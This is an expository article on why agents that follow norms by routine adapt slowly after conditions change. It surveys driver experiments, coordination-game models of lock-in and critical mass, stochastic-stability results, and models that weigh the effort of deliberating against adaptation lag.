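# Slow Adaptation in Agents That Follow Norms by Routine

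## What routine norm following is and how it causes delay

Routine norm following, or *routine compliance*, means following a norm without weighing the benefits and drawbacks of doing so each time. Most people do this for most of the day. They dress before leaving the house, queue at the counter and stop at red lights, and they would get little else done if they had to decide each time whether to do these things. But an agent that doesn't reconsider a norm may keep following it after conditions have changed and the norm has become useless or harmful.

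A driver should normally stop at a red light. But if the light has failed and stays red for ten minutes, or a police officer in the junction waves her on, a driver who keeps waiting is following an *obsolete norm*, one that yields less than an available alternative after a change in conditions. Her *adaptation lag* is the time, or the number of decisions, between that change and when she drops the norm. The lag lasts a few minutes for one driver at a junction, but it can last for generations in a group that keeps up a harmful custom.

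### Norms, conventions and habits

A *norm* is a behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and may enforce by sanctions, from a frown to a fine. A *convention* is a shared behaviour that each agent prefers to follow because the others do, with or without sanctions. *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) takes its definition of convention from the philosopher David Lewis. Under this definition, a pattern of behaviour in a recurrent situation is a convention if everyone in the group conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do, and if all of this is common knowledge.

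The difference shows when somebody breaks the rule. A pedestrian who walks on the wrong side of a crowded pavement bumps into people, so nobody needs to punish her. If she stops in the middle of the street to greet a friend, she may suffer no direct harm, but passers-by may tell her to move aside. Stopping at a red light has both features, since cross traffic relies on drivers to stop and the police fine those who don't.

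Mellema and colleagues describe habits as mainly unconscious patterns, set off by a cue, in which the behaviour has gradually become disconnected from its original goal. Other people have no particular stake in whether someone keeps to her habits, but they do have a stake in whether she follows a norm. Routine compliance means following a norm in the way one follows a habit.

Its opposite is *deliberate compliance*, where the agent compares the options on that occasion before following the norm. Much of the literature on social norms has described compliance this way. *The Rules We Live By* objects that, in ordinary life, people follow even important norms, such as those of fair exchange and reciprocity, without much thought for the consequences.

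In *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010) use a red light to describe how deliberate compliance becomes routine. At first, a driver calculates whether to stop at each light. Running it would save her time worth *g*, but with probability *p* she would pay a fine *F*, so she stops as long as *pF* is greater than *g*. Because the answer is always the same, she eventually brakes without calculating. This saves effort as long as the inequality holds. If a light gets stuck on red, *g* grows with every minute of waiting and may exceed *pF*, but she no longer compares them.

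### How deep a norm can go

*Internalization* is the process by which an agent comes to follow a norm for its own sake, without regard to reward or punishment. *Norm Internalisation in Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Neumann, 2010) uses it to distinguish norms from coercion. *Internalizing Norms* (Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì, 2010) defines it as a mental process that takes norms as inputs and produces new goals as outputs. Under both descriptions, an agent can internalize a norm and still deliberate about following it. For example, a driver on an empty road at three in the morning might consider whether to stop, and then stop because rules are rules.

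Andrighetto and colleagues allow for several depths of internalization, three of which matter for adaptation. At the shallowest, the goal of complying no longer depends on sanctions, but it still depends on what they call a *normative belief*, the belief that an action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted for certain people in a certain context. Before internalization, the driver needs both this belief and the expectation of a fine to form the goal of stopping. Afterwards, the belief is enough, but she would lose the goal if she learned that the rule had lapsed.

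At a deeper level, the goal becomes personal and no longer depends on the norm. Their example is a smoker who quits to comply with a norm and finds after a few days that he can taste food again, which gives him his own reason to abstain. Similarly, the driver might have come to enjoy the pause. Repealing the rule would then leave her goal unchanged.

At the deepest level, a red light triggers the sequence of movements that works the brake without the driver making a decision. She could hardly describe that sequence if asked. She may well still believe in the norm, but her belief doesn't cause her to brake.

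The level therefore determines what would change the behaviour. Learning that the rule no longer exists should be enough at the shallowest level but may have no effect at the deepest. Mellema and colleagues hold that once a behaviour is disconnected from its goal, information about its bad effects does not change it. *De-internalization* reverses internalization, and afterwards the agent again decides whether to comply.

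### Why the driver is still waiting

Suppose the light has been stuck for ten minutes and she has not moved. She may not have noticed that anything is wrong, or she may have noticed but still be waiting out of routine. She may also know that the norm is obsolete but stay put because she would lose by abandoning it alone.

People can apparently look at a change without taking it in. In *Do familiarity and expectations change perception?*, Martens and Fox (2007) had people drive the same simulated route repeatedly while a camera recorded their eye movements. For 24 drives, the drivers had priority at a certain intersection. The experimenters then took it away, with a new sign and new road markings. The drivers glanced at the sign, but only two of the 12 showed any response, and those two responded after they had already crossed the markings.

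A routine can also run even when the agent has understood the change. The driver sees the officer's wave, knows what it means, and brakes out of habit anyway. *Oops, I did it again* (Betsch, Haberstroh and colleagues, 2004) reports such relapses into a practised choice in over 70% of decisions under severe time pressure and over 30% under mild pressure.

In *The Danger of Incorrect Expectations in Driving*, Martens builds on Jens Rasmussen's model of task performance to explain these two failures by different mechanisms. Giving priority is an if-then task, and the driver's schema of the situation can be strong enough to shut out signals that do not fit it. Keeping in lane is automatic, with a direct link from stimulus to response, and it fails because no higher-level process controls the response. Braking at a red light probably involves both mechanisms to some degree.

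In *lock-in*, by contrast, an obsolete norm persists because no agent gains by abandoning it alone, however carefully it thinks. Suppose the lights work, but traffic has thinned so much that everyone would get through faster by treating the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. Each driver gets 2 if everyone follows the lights, 3 if everyone treats the junction as a four-way stop, and 0 if some do one and some the other, because then they collide. A driver who switches alone goes from 2 to 0, so drivers will keep obeying the lights even if they all know these payoffs. To change the norm, they need a *critical mass*, the share of the group that must switch before the rest follow.

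So thoughtlessness causes changes to go unnoticed and routines to misfire, but lock-in does not depend on it. An estimate of the harm from routine compliance should therefore leave out the delay that careful agents would also have suffered. In practice, the causes interact. If half the drivers at the junction follow the lights without looking, an alert driver has more reason not to switch, so their inattention keeps her locked in.

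### Telling the causes apart

All three drivers look alike to an observer on the pavement, who has to intervene to tell them apart. The natural first step is to tell the driver about the change. If she then moves off at once, she had not noticed it. Martens ran roughly this test in a simulator, turning an ordinary road into a No-Entry road after 19 drives. Some drivers who had only road signs to go by still drove in, even when an extra yellow sign announced a change. None of the drivers who heard a spoken message in the car drove in.

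*The failure to respond to changes in the road environment* (2018), which describes an experiment of the same design, adds that a general warning was enough for drivers to respond, even though it did not specify what had changed. The sign already gave that information, but the drivers had lacked a reason to attend to it. A voice in the car might also interrupt a routine directly, so the test is not entirely clean. Repetition did not cause the failure. Drivers on varied routes did no better than drivers on the same route, and people entered the No-Entry road even on their first drive. Their expectation came from the look of the road. Repeated exposure did shorten glances at signs in Martens's other studies, but drivers can evidently follow a routine on a road they have never seen.

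If the driver can describe the change and says she means to go, but still brakes, then her routine is overriding her intention. More time should help her. The difference that Betsch and colleagues found between severe and mild time pressure fits this, although haste could also keep people from noticing things. A locked-in driver complies even when she is informed and unhurried. She switches when she has good reason to think the others are about to, for example because the city has announced a date for the new rule. The announcement changes only what she expects other drivers to do.

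### What has changed

How soon an agent could react also depends on the kind of change. A change in payoffs can be almost invisible. A traffic light stuck on red looks like any other red light, and the drivers waiting at it look like any other queue. Mellema and colleagues mention Dutch motorways where the speed limit rose from 120 to 130 km/h. Many people kept to 120, especially just after the rise. Mellema and colleagues attribute this to habit but give no figures. The case illustrates a lag, but it doesn't prove that thoughtlessness caused it, since driving at 120 was still legal and drivers may have had reasons to do so, such as saving fuel.

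A change in what others do is easier to notice. When traffic lights fail, for example, a driver can see the cars ahead start to take turns. If the norm is a convention, such a change also alters the payoffs, because the value of conforming depends on what others do.

The people present may change while everyone's behaviour stays the same. Mellema and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who keeps to the right on an empty street in the middle of the night. This is harmless, but keeping to a routine is worse when the newcomer is a *non-complier*, an agent that breaks a norm while benefiting from others' compliance, such as a driver who runs a red light because he can count on the others to stop.

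An increase in the number of cases can be enough to make a routine obsolete. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, as described in Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But a car would sometimes request a confirmation check first, and the requests piled up. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. If this account is right (and the company has an interest in it), the rule for dark lights was fine, and the delay came from the routine of requesting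 checks, which the company had not reconsidered enough.

### Is internalization learning not to think?

The best-known account of thoughtless conformity is *Learning To Be Thoughtless*, by the economist Joshua Epstein (1999). Epstein observes that once a norm is entrenched, people conform without thinking. When he went upstairs to dress for work, for example, he never considered being a nudist for the day. He counts this thoughtlessness among the reasons norms are useful, since people would otherwise have to poll strangers in the street to find out whether to wear clothes. But he finds it "frightening" when the entrenched norm is one of discrimination. In his simulation, agents consult fewer neighbours the more those neighbours agree.

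Andrighetto and colleagues take Epstein to hold that internalization is learning not to think about norms. (The phrase is theirs; in the 1999 paper Epstein writes of "thinking" and "computing".) They object that this ignores the difference between acting from a sense of duty and acting from habit. It also doesn't explain how a driver who stops at red lights by pure routine can move on when a police officer waves him through. Something has to interrupt one routine, start the opposite one and settle the conflict between them. They want an account of "reversible routines", in which an agent can take back control of a norm that has become automatic. Their simulated agent, EMIL-I-A, therefore keeps a running estimate of a norm's *salience*, meaning how active and important the norm is in its group, and can return to deliberation when the estimate falls.

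The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Andrighetto and colleagues write that "thinking declines when norms gain force," which is consistent with Epstein's view. Epstein wants his imaginary coachmen "to start worrying again" if the norm begins to break down, so thoughtlessness is reversible in his account too.

Researchers still disagree about whether an agent that follows a norm without thought follows it *as a norm*. Epstein's agents match the majority and have no notion of duty. In Andrighetto and colleagues' work, agents that have internalized a norm reproach those who break it. This helps a good norm survive and would presumably help an obsolete one survive too.

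The two accounts also differ on what makes an agent start thinking about a norm again. For Epstein, it is disagreement in the behaviour of the people nearby. Andrighetto and colleagues add punishment, surveillance, the upkeep of road signs, and competing instructions such as the officer's. Their account is more convincing here, because drivers obey an officer's gesture even though it doesn't change what the majority is doing. But drivers who can interrupt a routine may not do so reliably. In the experiment by Martens and Fox, 10 of the 12 drivers passed a new sign and new markings without responding. The stuck light is a problem for both accounts. Everyone in the queue is waiting, so Epstein's driver sees no disagreement and looks around even less, while Andrighetto and colleagues treat such compliance as a sign that the norm is strong.

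## Mathematical models of why an outdated norm stays in place

No driver gains by being the first to treat a junction as a four-way stop, even if everyone would get through faster once all drivers did. How much this deters her from switching depends on how strongly the other drivers' choices affect her payoff. In *Understanding Norm Change*, De, Nau and Gelfand (2017) express the strength of that effect as a single number and work out when a worse norm survives despite a better alternative.

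### A game with an adjustable need for coordination

In the model, agents meet in pairs and each follows either norm A, which has payoff *a*, or norm B, which has payoff *b*. The *need for coordination*, *c*, is the fraction of its payoff, from 0 to 1, that an agent loses when its partner follows the other norm. The table shows the payoff to the agent in the row.

| | Partner follows A | Partner follows B |
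|---|---|---|
| **Agent follows A** | *a* | (1 − *c*)*a* |
| **Agent follows B** | (1 − *c*)*b* | *b* |

At *c* = 0 the partner's behaviour does not affect an agent's payoff, and at *c* = 1 a mismatch gives a payoff of zero, as when two drivers collide. De and colleagues use *c* to represent a contrast from cross-cultural psychology between "tight" societies, which have strong norms and punish deviance heavily, and "loose" ones, which tolerate deviance.

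Suppose B has become the better norm, so that *b* is greater than *a*, but everyone still follows A. An agent that stays with A gets *a*, and an agent that switches alone gets (1 − *c*)*b*. Switching therefore gains it nothing if *a* ≥ (1 − *c*)*b*, which rearranges to

*c* ≥ (*b* − *a*)/*b*.

This result formalizes lock-in, which sets in once *c* reaches one third if *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.5. By the same inequality, a new norm would attract someone acting alone only if it were worth more than *a*/(1 − *c*). It would have to be worth more than twice as much as the old norm at *c* = 0.5, and more than ten times as much at *c* = 0.9. At *c* = 1, no improvement is large enough.

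Once some agents have switched, the choice depends on how many. Let *x* be the share that follows A. An agent that follows A can expect *a*(1 − *c* + *cx*), and one that follows B can expect *b*(1 − *cx*). The two are equal when

*x* = (*b* − (1 − *c*)*a*)/(*c*(*a* + *b*)).

Above this share A gives the higher payoff, and below it B does. The boundary is unstable because after a small move to either side, agents gain by moving further in the same direction. In the example with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.5, the boundary at *c* = 0.5 is 80%, so more than 20% of agents must switch to B before the rest follow. At *c* = 1 it is 60%, so more than 40% must switch. The junction, with its payoffs of 2 and 3, has the same boundary as the *c* = 1 case because only the ratio of the payoffs matters. At *c* = 1/3 the boundary is 100%, so a lone agent gains nothing by switching, but even a tiny group on B would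 lead the rest to follow.

The critical mass rises with *c*, but only up to *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is less than half whenever B is better. In this game, a better norm therefore never needs a majority before it starts to spread.

De and colleagues model the speed of change with the *replicator dynamic*, a standard equation in which a norm's share grows when its followers earn more than the average and shrinks when they earn less, as if people were copying those who do well. When *c* is below the threshold, everyone ends up on B, but a greater need for coordination slows the start. Solving the equation for the example shows that a population with *c* = 0.3 takes nearly twice as long to go from 5% on B to 95% as one with *c* = 0, and that it spends more than three quarters of that time reaching 50%. After B's share reaches *b*/(*a* + *b*), here 60%, the population with the greater need for coordination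 changes faster.

At *c* = 0.3, the population lags only because its members copy one another, so this slowness is not lock-in. An agent that switches alone gets 1.05 instead of 1, and would switch at once if it compared the payoffs. Above the threshold, an agent that compared the payoffs would stay with A, so more careful thought would not end the delay.

### Simulations with neighbours and explorers

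The equations assume an infinite population in which anyone may meet anyone. To remove that assumption, De and colleagues placed 2,500 agents on a grid with wrap-around edges, so that each had four neighbours. In every round, an agent played the game with its neighbours and then compared its total with that of one random neighbour. The better the neighbour had done, the more likely the agent was to copy it. (The printed formula has a reversed sign, which would make agents copy the less successful, but this error is presumably in the text and not in the simulation.) With a small probability, called the *exploration rate*, an agent tried a norm at random.

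De and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each of *c* = 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Norm B had a payoff of 1.15 and norm A a payoff of 1 until round 2,500 of 6,000, when the payoffs swapped. They report that populations with a low need for coordination moved to the newly better norm sooner, and that with a high enough need a population may not move at all. They explain this by the same equilibrium analysis as before, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the threshold for lock-in with these payoffs is only about *c* = 0.13. All three populations were well above it, with critical masses between roughly 40% and 47%. In a well-mixed population, a few random explorers would fall far short of the critical mass. On a grid, they can form a cluster in which most of an agent's neighbours already follow the new norm, which probably accounts for the switching.

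In a further set of simulations, each agent's strategy included an exploration rate between 0 and 0.5, and agents copied a neighbour's rate along with its norm. The payoffs now swapped every 75 rounds, because agents that never explore do best in an environment that rarely changes. Most agents ended up with very low exploration rates when the need for coordination was high, but more of them explored when it was low. This is probably because an explorer in a tightly coordinated population loses most of its payoff whenever it tries the other norm, so its neighbours have little reason to copy it.

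A high need for coordination delays change because it raises the critical mass and reduces the number of explorers who might form one. Members of such a population avoid experimenting because they lose so much by it, not because they lack curiosity. De and colleagues caution that models of this sort do not predict exact numbers for real societies.

Different reasons for conforming can produce the same pattern of long stability followed by sudden collapse. In *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures* (De, Nau and colleagues, 2018), each agent puts a weight *m* on siding with the majority, whatever the majority does, and a weight 1 − *m* on the payoff. If there is a sharp line between following a norm and breaking it, a better norm can spread from a minority only when *m* is below *d*/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the difference in payoffs. For *d* = 0.7, the limit is about 0.41. Among populations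 below the limit, the more conformist ones start slowly but change faster than the others once the new norm has a majority. Change followed much the same course in the earlier game, where agents conformed because a mismatch lowered their payoff.

### How chance ends a convention

Under the replicator equation, a population locked into a convention never leaves it, but real conventions do end. Two papers propose that people occasionally deviate and that eventually enough of them do so at once to end the convention. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, supposes that players drawn at random from a large population each make the best reply to a sample of what others did in the past. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, study a finite population in which successful strategies spread while random "mutations" keep disturbing them.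 Weidenholzer's (2010) survey of this literature, *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, explains that a deviation could be a mistake, a deliberate experiment, or the action of a newcomer who doesn't know the custom.

Any number of agents may deviate at once by chance, so the population eventually leaves every convention, but it leaves some far more easily than others. In the example at *c* = 0.5, just over 20% of agents must deviate to overturn A, and just over 80% to overturn B. If deviations are rare, overturning B is so much less likely than overturning A that the population spends almost all its time at B. A convention with this property is called *stochastically stable*.

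In the game of De and colleagues, the stochastically stable norm is always the better one, because the better norm never needs a majority. This doesn't hold for coordination games in general. Goyal and Janssen (1997), in *Non-Exclusive Conventions and Social Coordination*, give the example of researchers who choose between two electronic networks. Two users of the superior network get 10 each, and two users of the inferior one get 8 each. When users of different networks deal with each other, the one on the superior network gets 4 and the one on the inferior network gets 7. A researcher who is equally likely to meet a user of either network can therefore expect 7 from the superior one and 7.5 from the inferior one, which makes the inferior one *risk-dominant*. More than 57% of researchers must switch to overturn the inferior network, but only 43% to overturn the superior one. Chance therefore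 favours the inferior network in the long run, although everybody would be better off if they all used the superior one.

The long run can be very long in a large population. If each agent in the *c* = 0.5 example independently deviates from the best reply in 5% of periods, and otherwise responds to what the population did in the period before, three or more agents in a group of ten deviate together about once in 87 periods. In a group of 100, the equivalent is 21 or more, which happens about once in 48 million periods. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) finds that history largely determines what people do in large populations where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

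Ellison also finds that the wait need not grow with the population, as it does under uniform mixing, when people interact with only a few neighbours. Suppose the 100 agents form a circle and each deals only with the agent on either side. At *c* = 0.5, an agent with one neighbour on A and one on B can expect 0.75 from A and 1.125 from B, so it chooses B. If two adjacent agents happen to deviate to B together, both therefore stay on B, and the agents next to them switch in the following period. B then spreads around the whole circle. Such a pair turns up every few periods, and a larger circle produces more of them.

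Local interaction speeds up the spread of whichever convention is risk-dominant, even if it is the worse one. In Goyal and Janssen's example, 100 researchers sit along a line and deal with the two nearest colleagues on each side. If subscribing to two networks is expensive, the inferior network spreads to everyone, even when 90 researchers start on the superior one and only ten on the inferior one. If a second subscription costs less than 0.5, researchers at the border take out both, and the superior network wins. At a cost of 1, the two networks coexist. An agent that can easily follow either norm doesn't have to wait for others to switch, so for conventions such as languages or software, how easily people can keep a second option may matter more than how carefully they think about the first.

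Arieli and Young note in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* that the work on networks mostly covers very simple games, such as those with two players and two options, and that nobody knows whether it extends to more general ones. Weidenholzer reports Bergin and Lipman's finding that the predictions for well-mixed populations depend on how deviations arise. If followers of one norm deviate less often than followers of another, the first norm may last even though fewer deviations would overturn it. Routine could matter here, because people who follow a norm out of habit probably try alternatives less often than people who reconsider it.

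### Inferior conventions that nobody defends

Belloc and Bowles (2013) show in *The Persistence of Inferior Cultural-Institutional Conventions* that a bad institution can last even without a powerful group that benefits from it and blocks reform. They accept that such groups, a common explanation for lasting bad institutions, do sometimes play this role. In their model, members of two classes, such as workers and employers, meet in pairs, and the workers choose a social norm while the employers choose a contract. Belloc and Bowles use idealized versions of two car makers as examples: Volkswagen, where joint management goes with cooperative workers, and Fiat, where top-down management goes with a workforce that opposes it. Both sides would do better under the Volkswagen arrangement. But a Fiat owner who offered joint management to hostile workers would do worse, and so would a worker who became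 cooperative under top-down management.

Agents in this model usually make the best reply to what the other class did in the previous period, but sometimes deviate. The probability of a deviation is 1/(1 + *e*^(*β*Δ)), where Δ is the payoff the agent would lose by deviating and *β* measures how reliably the agent picks the option with the higher payoff. Belloc and Bowles call *β* the agent's degree of rationality. The convention changes when enough members of either class deviate in the same period.

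They find that a larger advantage for the superior convention shortens the expected wait. A larger loss from deviating or a larger population lengthens it, and greater rationality lengthens it enormously. Suppose each class has 20 members and the payoffs are 2, 3 and 0, as at the junction. Eight members of a class must then deviate together. With *β* = 1, each deviates with a probability of about 12%, and their formula gives an expected wait of roughly 450 periods. With *β* = 2, the probability falls below 2%, and the wait rises to roughly 450 million periods.

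Habit plays no part in Belloc and Bowles's model. They write that "inertia is not involved", since their agents remember only one period. They also doubt that customs last simply because parents pass them on to their children. They calculate that, at plausible rates of transmission, differences between populations would fade within a few generations if nothing else sustained them. And they point to long-standing practices that ended or retreated quickly, such as apartheid in South Africa, honorific pronouns in many European languages and female genital cutting in parts of Africa.

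So people who keep up a harmful custom for centuries are not necessarily thoughtless. Research on imitation further weakens the link between thoughtlessness and bad norms. Weidenholzer describes copying the most successful person in view as a cruder rule than making the best reply, yet in several models the agents that copy reach the better convention, while those that calculate their best reply settle on the safer one. The risk of a mismatch keeps the calculating agents at the safer convention, but the copying agents ignore that risk.

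Blaming thoughtlessness for a delay requires evidence that a person could have gained by switching alone, or that (1 − *c*)*b* was greater than *a* in the notation of De and colleagues. Historians seldom know these quantities, but experimenters can set them in advance. Experimenters have also measured critical mass in groups of people.

The agents in Belloc and Bowles's result are "rational" only in the narrow sense that they respond to the recent past and never look ahead. People with more foresight might organize a joint switch, which would shorten the wait for a new norm. Belloc and Bowles show how much this could help with an example in which all the employees of a firm conform or deviate together, so that 1,000 workers in firms of 50 behave like a population of 20. They add that the deviations behind real transitions, such as strikes and protests, are collective and intentional, so independent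 random errors represent them poorly.

### What the models leave out

The models' largest omission is the effort of deciding. An agent that makes best replies works out its best option afresh whenever it has a chance to revise. Weidenholzer mentions this effort as a reason why people might imitate instead, but the payoffs in these games do not include it. The models therefore do not count the effort that routine compliance saves, so they can't show whether that saving is worth a longer adaptation lag.

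The models also assume that agents notice a change. When De and colleagues swap the payoffs, every agent's earnings reflect the swap in the next round, and its neighbours compare those earnings correctly. The model has no equivalent of the drivers in Martens and Fox's simulator who looked at a new sign but kept driving as before.

In coordination games, sanctions appear only indirectly, as part of what an agent loses through a mismatch. Noblit and Hadfield (2023), in *Normative Conflict and Normative Change*, model them explicitly, with agents who contribute to one of two public goods and punish anyone who contributes to the other. A lone dissenter in a group of *n* has *n* − 1 opponents. Her private gain from the new behaviour must exceed what she loses by being punished by all of them and by punishing them in return. If each of these losses is 1 per opponent, a dissenter in a group of 50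 needs a private gain of more than 98. The new norm's benefit to the group doesn't help her, because she receives only a small share of what she contributes. Noblit and Hadfield find that the norm can still change if a member loses more from a conflict with the dissenter than from a conflict with everyone else combined, but they consider the conditions for this highly restrictive. Coordination games therefore probably understate how firmly an obsolete norm can hold when people enforce it by punishment.

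Every agent in the game of De and colleagues follows the same rule, so the game does not show what happens when some people follow a norm by routine and others pay attention to the payoffs. It can easily be extended to include both. If, at *c* = 0.5, half the population follows A by routine whatever the payoffs, the critical mass is still 20% of the whole population, but it must all come from the attentive half. More than 40% of the attentive agents must therefore switch before the rest gain by following. If more than 80% of the population follows A by routine, the attentive agents lose by switching even if they all do it together. At *c* = 1, this happens once routine followers exceed 60%. When *c* is below one third, an attentive agent gains by switching alone, however many others follow A by routine.

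## Mathematical models that weigh saved thinking against slow adaptation

A short calculation shows when the effort saved by routine compliance is worth a longer adaptation lag. It uses invented numbers for illustration and does not come from a published model.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that deliberating costs *k* per decision and that following an obsolete norm loses *d* per decision. Conditions change every *T* decisions, and each change makes the current norm obsolete. An agent that always deliberates pays *kT* between one change and the next. An agent that forms routines has an adaptation lag of *L* decisions after each change, and so loses *dL*. It then deliberates for *n* decisions until the new norm has become routine, at a cost of *kn*, and pays nothing more until the next change. Its total of *kn* + *dL* is smaller than *kT* when

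*k*(*T* − *n*) > *dL*.

With *k* = 0.02, *d* = 1, *L* = 50 and *n* = 10, *T* must exceed 2,510. A driver who passes ten traffic lights a day makes that many decisions in about eight months, and the meaning of a red light changes far less often.

Since *n* is usually small compared with *T*, the condition is roughly *L*/*T* < *k*/*d*. This means the share of decisions in which the agent follows an obsolete norm must be below *k*/*d*, which is 2% in the example.

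The calculation favors the deliberating agent by assuming that it adapts at once and never makes a mistake. If it also took 20 decisions to adapt, only the other 30 would count against routine, and the break-even interval would fall to 1,510. Delay caused by lock-in also drops out because it affects both agents. The calculation further assumes that each obsolete decision costs the same, that the lag does not grow with the length of the preceding stable period, and that non-compliers do not exploit the routine follower, which would add to its losses.

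A third agent could do better than both by following the norm by routine but deliberating at every tenth decision. If one check is always enough to detect a change, this agent loses about 5 to checks over 2,510 decisions and another 4.5, on average, between the change and the next check. The other two agents each lose about 50. An agent can therefore keep most of the benefit of routine and still adapt quickly, provided it knows how often to check.

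### How a practised agent stops checking

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, propose a rule for when an agent should stop to think. Their agent can evaluate an action in two ways. Its *habitual* system quickly looks up a value learned from past rewards. Its *goal-directed* system works out what the action would lead to, which takes longer, but they assume that the answer is always right. The agent deliberates about an action only if

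value of perfect information > average reward per unit of time × time needed to deliberate.

The right-hand side is what the agent could have earned by acting instead of thinking. The left-hand side is the value of information, which is above zero only if the information might change the agent's choice, by showing that an action that looked inferior is the best or that the one that looked best is worse than another. The habitual system stores a probability distribution for the value of each action, and the agent uses these distributions to estimate what the information would be worth.

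For example, suppose an agent estimates from experience that following a norm is worth 10, and that breaking it has a one in ten chance of being worth 14 and is otherwise worth less than 10. Finding out the true value of breaking the norm would gain the agent 4 with a probability of 0.1, an expected gain of 0.4. If the agent receives an average reward of 1 per second and needs half a second to deliberate, it gives up 0.5 in reward by deliberating. This is more than the expected gain, so the agent follows the norm without deliberating.

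Practice makes the stored values more certain and moves them apart, so the information gained by deliberating loses value. Keramati and colleagues simulated an agent that learns to press a lever and then collect food worth 1. They then lowered the food's value to −1, as if it had made the agent ill, and tested the agent with the lever but without food. After 40 rounds of training, the agent was still deliberating, and its probability of pressing the lever fell at once to 50%, the same as for the alternative. In a second simulation, with 240 rounds of training, the agent stopped deliberating after about 100 rounds and kept pressing the lever after the food was devalued. In experiments, rats likewise respond less for devalued food after moderate training, but not after extensive training.

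The practised agent's goal-directed system already contains the new value of the food. But the agent uses only its habitual records to decide whether to consult that system, and those records date from before the change. It starts deliberating again after a series of unrewarded presses has two effects. The stored values of its options move closer together, which makes thinking more useful, and its average reward falls, so it gives up less reward by taking time to think.

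By the same rule, an agent should be slower to notice a missed opportunity than a loss. If the old norm still yields the same reward when a better one becomes available, the agent's average reward and stored values don't change, so nothing prompts it to think until it happens to try the alternative. The agents in this model sometimes choose the option that looks worse, but they do so less often the bigger the old norm's lead was.

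An agent keeps deliberating when two options are about equally good. When Keramati and colleagues offered two levers with different but equally valuable foods, the agent was still deliberating after 240 rounds, and it promptly turned away from the lever whose food they had spoiled. Rats did the same in the one experiment that offered them both levers at once. Lags should therefore be longest for norms that used to be clearly better than the alternatives.

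People's reaction times give some support for the rule. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, people learned by trial and error when to touch a screen, and the experimenters later reversed the correct responses without warning. Participants responded more slowly while they were working out each set of correct responses than after they had learned it. The simulated agent also slowed down, but only a few trials after the reversal, because its stored values first had to become uncertain again.

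Keramati and colleagues show that their rule strikes an approximately optimal balance between speed and accuracy if the goal-directed system has perfect information, which they consider their most challenging assumption. They also point out that spoken instructions affect only the goal-directed system, and so do not change the estimate that determines whether the agent deliberates. A practised agent would therefore ignore a spoken warning, but every driver who heard one in Martens's simulator responded to it. People can evidently interrupt a routine in ways that the rule does not include.

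### One intuition for different situations

A routine can also fail because the agent applies it in the wrong situation. *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (Bear and Rand, 2016) models agents that meet in pairs and either cooperate or defect. In the standard example, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 4. A share *p* of encounters are repeated games, in which two cooperators get 3 each and any other combination gives both players 0, because agents stop cooperating with a partner who defects. The rest are one-shot games, in which defecting always gives the higher payoff.

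An agent that acts on intuition makes the same choice in both kinds of game. It can deliberate to find out which game it is in, but doing so lowers its payoff by an amount drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each encounter. Natural selection shapes its intuitive choice, its choice in each game after deliberating, and the largest reduction it will accept to deliberate.

Bear and Rand find that selection favours one of two strategies. *Intuitive defectors* always defect and never deliberate. *Dual-process cooperators* cooperate by intuition but defect if they deliberate and find that the game is one-shot. In *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (2017), Bear, Kagan and Rand give the exact conditions. Dual-process cooperation is an equilibrium if *p* is greater than the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit, here 1/4, and selection favours it from about *p* = 0.3. These agents deliberate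 when doing so costs no more than 1 − *p*, which is the cost of cooperating times the share of games in which deliberating lets them avoid it.

At *p* = 0.6, agents deliberate whenever the effort would take less than 0.4 from their payoff, which happens in 40% of encounters. They lose an average of 0.08 per encounter to deliberation and another 0.24 to needless cooperation in one-shot games, for a total of 0.32. They would lose 0.50 if they always deliberated and 0.40 if they never did, so they do best by deliberating only when it takes little effort.

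A population of intuitive defectors stays locked into never deliberating, because deliberation benefits one agent only if others deliberate too. A defector gains from deliberating only if the game turns out to be repeated and its partner cooperates, and a partner that also defects by intuition will cooperate only if it deliberates. At *p* = 0.2, an agent should give up at most 60% as much payoff to deliberate as its partner would. If the partner would give up as much as 0.5, the agent should give up at most 0.3, so the partner should give up at most 0.18, and so on until neither deliberates.

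*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation* (Jagau and van Veelen, 2017) shows that this result depends on how the costs of deliberation vary. Bear and Rand make every cost between 0 and 1 equally likely. With other distributions, selection can also favour *dual-process defectors*, which defect by intuition but cooperate when they deliberate and find that the game is repeated. Suppose *p* is still 0.2 but deliberation nearly always costs about 0.2. A partner that accepts costs up to 0.5 will then deliberate in almost every encounter, so the agent should accept costs up to almost 0.6, and the spiral down to zero never starts.

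In a summary for the *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam* (2016), Jagau describes two further extensions of the model. If agents can adjust their behaviour during a repeated game, some of them wait to see whether the game continues instead of deliberating about which game they are in. If agents can see whether their partner is deliberating, they may strategically choose not to deliberate.

Rand and his co-authors have not defended the assumption about costs. Bear and colleagues list it among their model's limitations, and Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, acknowledge that other distributions allow dual-process defectors to succeed. Deliberation can therefore promote or undermine cooperation, depending on which intuition it corrects.

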